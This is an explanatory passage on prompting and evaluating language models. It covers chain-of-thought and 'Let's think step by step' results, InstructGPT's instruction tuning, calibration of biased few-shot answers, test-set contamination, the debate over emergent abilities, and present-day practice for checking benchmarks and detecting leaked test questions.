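Wei and colleagues tested some other explanations with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The model solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with standard demonstrations and 14.3% with chains of thought. Replacing the reasoning in the demonstrations with a row of dots gave 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, which suggests that the model used the steps to reach its answer. The model scored 5.4% with only an equation before the answer, and Wei and colleagues thought this was because the problems were too hard to turn into an equation without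 working through them in words.

The style of the reasoning mattered less on maths problems. Three of the researchers each wrote their own chains of thought, and LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% with them. Scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% on a task about whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Two of the researchers also couldn't write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third researcher's prompt the model did it perfectly.

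### "Let's think step by step"

Wei and colleagues did not report how well their models did without demonstrations. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested models without them in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, whose title is a reply to that of the GPT-3 paper. They removed the demonstrations and started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". After the model wrote its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and let it finish.

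The table gives results for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of problems that still take several steps.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight demonstrations, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On GSM8K, the one sentence improved accuracy about four-fifths as much as eight demonstrations with reasoning did, so most of the ability was already in the model and the demonstrations mainly brought it out. The demonstrations still scored eight points higher than the sentence on GSM8K and fourteen points higher on MultiArith.

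Demonstrations also have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used chains of thought from multiple-choice common-sense questions as demonstrations, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% with the general instruction. The instruction works unchanged on many kinds of problems, though it didn't improve scores on common-sense questions.

The exact wording of the prompt affected accuracy. Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had tried on only a few examples a year earlier, gave 72.2% accuracy on MultiArith. "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

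Kojima and colleagues also found large gains from the instruction in the original GPT-3 and PaLM. It is therefore unlikely that the instruction worked on text-davinci-002 only because OpenAI had taught that model to respond to it during additional training, though they could not inspect the training data to check.

### From the prompt into the weights

Prompt engineering tries to improve a model's output without changing the model. Developers could also change the model so that it needed less careful prompting. The original GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned to continue web pages rather than do what a user asks, and a plain instruction often failed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that users seldom sent GPT-3 such instructions.

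Their solution was a form of instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a wide range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and answers. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used its predictions as a reward and adjusted GPT-3's weights to increase that reward. They called the result InstructGPT.

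The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions reduced this to 71%, closing about two-fifths of the gap to an even 50% split. The contractors also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, chose InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the first group wasn't simply favouring a model trained on its own preferences.

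Google's researchers had already tried instruction tuning in 2021, using standard language datasets with an instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on datasets of this kind, and the resulting model did much worse than InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half of these requests were for the model to write something, and only 3.5% were for it to classify a text, a common task in research datasets.

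*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now also fine-tune models to reason in steps, which has lowered the model size at which chain-of-thought reasoning works. They can also train a small model on the reasoning of a much larger one. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write long chains of thought even when the prompt contains no demonstration. DeepSeek-R1's developers reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently lowered its performance, and they advised users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples.

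### Do examples still help?

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demonstrations with reasoning still helped newer models not built specially for reasoning. The tests used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, on instruction-tuned models from several families, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

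On GSM8K, few-shot prompts at first seemed better, but this was largely due to a fault in the scoring. Common evaluation programs took the last number in the output as the model's answer. If a model put 18 in the box and then mentioned that the work had taken 3 days, its answer was scored as 3. Demonstrations made this less likely because they showed the model how to end its answer. When the researchers scored the number in the box instead, zero-shot prompts did better than few-shot prompts, though only the zero-shot scores had been corrected. In later experiments that corrected all the scores, the demonstrations mostly brought no improvement.

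Cheng and colleagues then tried to find demonstrations that would help. They selected examples with several published methods, varied the number of examples, and had two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, write the solutions. Demonstrations with these solutions worked better than the traditional ones but only occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half of the text in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually made little difference, especially for the largest model. Apparently the tested models made little use of the reasoning in the examples.

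Older and weaker models did benefit from worked examples in the prompt. Llama 2 and the first Qwen model, both with 7 billion parameters, solved clearly more problems with them, as did a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. This held even with the corrected scoring, so the examples must have improved more than just the format of the answers. Cheng and colleagues think newer models have already learned these patterns of reasoning in training. If so, their results are compatible with those from 2022, since the earlier models had more to gain.

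Their study covers only mathematics, where a short instruction makes it clear what counts as an answer. Other tasks are harder to describe. Reynolds and McDonell criticized few-shot prompts but still recommended examples for tasks that need an unusual format or that are easier to show than to explain. In Brown and colleagues' request for a table of 200-metre world records, for example, one sample row shows the model which columns the user wants, which it could not work out through better reasoning.

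## Did GPT-3's few-shot scores measure learning from a few examples?

Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3's few-shot scores as a measure of what the model could do with 10 to 100 examples and no further training. Later researchers doubted this for three reasons. The GPT-3 team had used labelled examples outside the prompt to decide how to test the model. The scores also depended on arbitrary features of the prompt. Finally, GPT-3's training data might have included the test questions or many similar ones.

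### How the team scored GPT-3

The researchers drew a new random set of demonstrations for each test question, usually from the task's training set. LAMBADA has no labelled training set, so they used its development set, which contains labelled examples set aside for tuning a method. The original Winograd puzzles come as a single set, so they drew both the demonstrations and the test questions from it.

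More demonstrations usually helped, but not always. Where a task had separate development and test sets, the team tried a few different numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best one on the test set. Some test sets were private, and GPT-3 was often too large to run on the organisers' servers, so some published results are development-set scores.

The researchers usually compared multiple-choice options by averaging each option's probability over its tokens, so that long options weren't at a disadvantage. On three datasets, they also divided an option's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, which offset the advantage of common words and gave better results on the development set. Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.03 after the question and "basalt" has 0.02. If their probabilities after "Answer:" alone are 0.006 and 0.001,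 the ratios are 5 and 20, and the program picks "basalt".

### Labelled examples outside the prompt

A researcher who tests prompts on hundreds of labelled examples is using all of those examples, even if only ten of them appear in the final prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, called this "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that it should be compared with methods that train on all of those examples. In "true few-shot learning", the researcher has only a few examples in total, including any used to choose the prompt.

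They tested the difference on nine models, from a GPT-2 variant with 82 million parameters to the largest GPT-3. The tasks covered 41 factual relations, such as a person's place of birth, with about 12 wordings for each. Every prompt had five demonstrations, and the researchers had to choose a wording using only those five. In one method, cross-validation, they put four of the examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the fifth's answer, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. In the other, they scored the model's prediction of each example from the ones before it.

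Both methods did only slightly better than picking a prompt wording at random. The prompts they chose scored on average 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Sometimes it chose a prompt much worse than average. Perez and colleagues also tried using up to 40 examples to choose the prompt, but only on models with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer, and found no consistent improvement.

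GPT-3's published scores can't be corrected just by subtracting 5 to 7 points, because Perez and colleagues picked the best wording by its accuracy on the test questions, so part of that wording's lead is probably luck. The GPT-3 team also chose its demonstrations at random and tried only a few values of K, though it did experiment with wordings on some tasks. It had also disclosed its use of development sets.

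The objection affects the level of the scores more than the trend with model size. Choosing prompts without extra examples closed a similarly small part of the gap at every size, so a stricter test would probably lower scores at all sizes without weakening the trend much. A well-chosen K also can't explain the trend on the symbol-removal task, because the GPT-3 paper plotted accuracy for the whole range of K. But tuning the wording of prompts could have exaggerated the trend. Perez and colleagues found that the best wording for one model worked well for models of similar size and less well for others. If the GPT-3 team chose wordings based on the largest model's results, those wordings would have favoured it.

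The scores of competing few-shot methods also depended on how their settings were chosen. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE tasks, fine-tunes a much smaller model on 32 examples. It averaged 77.2 with the best settings that Perez and colleagues tried, but only about 73 when they chose the settings using the 32 examples alone. GPT-3 averaged 73.2 in the same comparison.

### Biased answers

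GPT-3's answers also depended on features of the prompt that had nothing to do with the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and had it label others as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, hardly better than guessing, to 93.4%.

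The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on film reviews, averaging 93.6% accuracy over five random sets of four demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. But on CB, where the model judges whether a text supports a statement, it averaged 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to GPT-3's bias towards three kinds of answers: those that appeared often in the prompt, those near its end, and those that were common in the training data. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

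Their correction starts by replacing the test input with "N/A". This has no content to judge, so if the model still prefers one answer, the preference must come from the rest of the prompt or from the model's training. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for "N/A", and then 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Taken at face value, the review is positive. The correction divides each probability by its value for "N/A":

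positive: 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86

negative: 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

The corrected answer is "negative", because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review. The GPT-3 team applied the same idea when it divided by the probability after "Answer:". But Zhao and colleagues keep the demonstrations in the prompt when they measure the bias, so their method also corrects for biases that the demonstrations cause.

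Zhao and colleagues reported that the correction, which needs no extra labelled data, raised accuracy by up to 30 points. It helped even when the prompt contained no examples, which matters for the GPT-3 paper's central claim that larger models gain more from examples. The table averages the accuracies they published for their six classification tasks.

| Model and scoring | Zero-shot | Eight demonstrations | Gain |
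|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, uncorrected | 43.1 | 50.0 | 6.9 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, corrected | 51.9 | 63.6 | 11.7 |
| 175 billion parameters, uncorrected | 45.5 | 71.4 | 25.9 |
| 175 billion parameters, corrected | 62.1 | 77.3 | 15.2 |

The large model gained almost four times as much from demonstrations as the small one without the correction, but only 1.3 times as much with it. On these tasks, much of the large model's extra gain therefore came from demonstrations offsetting a bias towards certain answers, which a simple division could also offset. The comparison covers only two models and six tasks, and one task accounted for half of the small model's corrected gain. On a test of factual recall, the large model still gained more after the correction, with 33.5 points compared with 19.8 for the small model.

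The instability doesn't undermine the published scores much, because the GPT-3 team drew new demonstrations for each test question. Each score therefore averages over many prompts and can't be the result of one lucky ordering. The biases also mostly lowered accuracy, so the scores may understate what GPT-3 could do with a better scoring method. But an average over random prompts is a poor guide to the accuracy a user will get from a single prompt.

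### Test questions in the training data

Brown and colleagues expected some of their test questions to be on the web pages that GPT-3 trained on. They searched for overlaps and tried to remove them before training, but a bug left some in. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they measured the effect afterwards. They flagged every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged examples with its score on the full test. On a quarter of the benchmarks they flagged more than half the examples, but in most cases the two scores barely differed.

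"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" marks two sets of results with an asterisk because some of the test examples may have been in the training data. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the researchers flagged 29% of the examples, and accuracy was 3 points lower on the rest. Memorisation may not explain the drop, since a model one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, which could memorise much less, had a similar one. The researchers suspected that the flagged examples were simply easier, but they could not prove it. On the Winograd puzzles, they flagged 45% and found a drop of 2.6%. The training data did contain 132 of these puzzles, though in a different format from the test. The researchers also left out several benchmarks that were almost entirely in the training data.

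Many of the flags were false alarms. On three reading tests, the researchers flagged over 90% of the examples, but in every case they checked, the training data contained only the passage and not the questions and answers. The method could also miss a real benefit from memorisation if the unflagged examples happened to be easier. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because so many scores hardly changed and because small models, which probably memorise little, showed similar changes.

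A model that hasn't seen any test questions can also have an unfair advantage if its training data includes many other labelled examples of the same task, because it has then seen far more than the few examples in the prompt. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for this in 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series. They used 16 classification datasets, some released before a model's training cutoff and some after, and checked whether each model did better than always guessing the most common label.

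Models beat this baseline much more often on datasets from before their cutoff than on later ones. The researchers also tried to get the models to produce examples of the tasks. Among the 51 pairings of a model with a later dataset where this failed, the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin only once. Conventional fine-tuned models did about as well on the newer datasets as on the older ones, which suggests that the newer datasets weren't simply harder.

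Li and Flanigan found weaker evidence of contamination in the original 2020 GPT-3 than in later versions, starting with text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When they asked the later versions for training examples from a task, the models could often write some. The original GPT-3 couldn't follow such a request, so its failure to produce examples doesn't show whether its training data contained them.

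They also could not measure how much contamination had raised the scores. Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA at classifying film reviews, and its fine-tuning data contained eight examples of that task. But Alpaca also beat LLaMA by 24.2 points on another task for which they found no examples in the data, so the eight examples may not explain the gain on film reviews.

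This objection is partly about what counts as few-shot learning. Brown and colleagues never claimed that every task was new to GPT-3. Examples of a task in the training data don't make a few-shot score false, but they make it more likely that the model recognized the task rather than learned it from the prompt.

Copies of the test itself in the training data are a more serious problem. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a set of competition maths problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to accuracy, but around 100 copies raised it sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

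GPT-3's training covered less than half of its filtered web data, so the model probably did not see many copies of a test unless the test appeared on many pages. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and GPT-3 is about 500 times as large as their largest model.

### Sudden jumps in arithmetic

The choice of score can also change how an ability appears to grow with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family became a standard example. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps in performance came from all-or-nothing scoring. If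 a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement looked smooth.

This remains disputed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found sudden improvements on two multiple-choice exams when the score was the probability of the correct answer, though it compared models by their error at predicting text rather than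 by their size.

### What evaluators do now

Perez and colleagues recommended that researchers report every prompt they consider and count all labelled examples used to make any choice, including those outside the prompt. More recently, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried about 40 prompts per task on six small embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that programs can compare their meanings. The choice of prompts could move a model from last place to first.

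Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They first scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, as the GPT-3 team had done. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 then ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. When they let the model write an answer and had a second model judge whether it was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to about half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable.

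These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, because the models were instruction-tuned and the researchers varied the template rather than the order of demonstrations. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When human graders marked answers to a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites evidence that even strong models do much worse with their least favourable prompts.

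Automatic scoring also needs checking. Cheng and colleagues found that a scoring fault had made zero-shot prompts look worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program scored a maths benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70%, and they helped its developers fix it.

To limit contamination, some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in their files. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that developers can use the string to filter those files out of training data, and that evaluators can use it to check whether a model has seen them. Evaluators also change the details of familiar tasks to see whether scores drop.

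Few-shot prompts have also become a way to detect leaked test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported tests of four base models, which have had pre-training but no instruction tuning. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, word for word with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

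The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is harsher than the GPT-3 paper's. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including 36 of the 40 that leaked. Leaving out the leaked questions, as the GPT-3 paper did, gives 44 out of 60, or 73%, while counting them as wrong gives 44 out of 100. The harsher method removes all credit for detected leaks, but it also marks down answers that the model could have got right without the leak.
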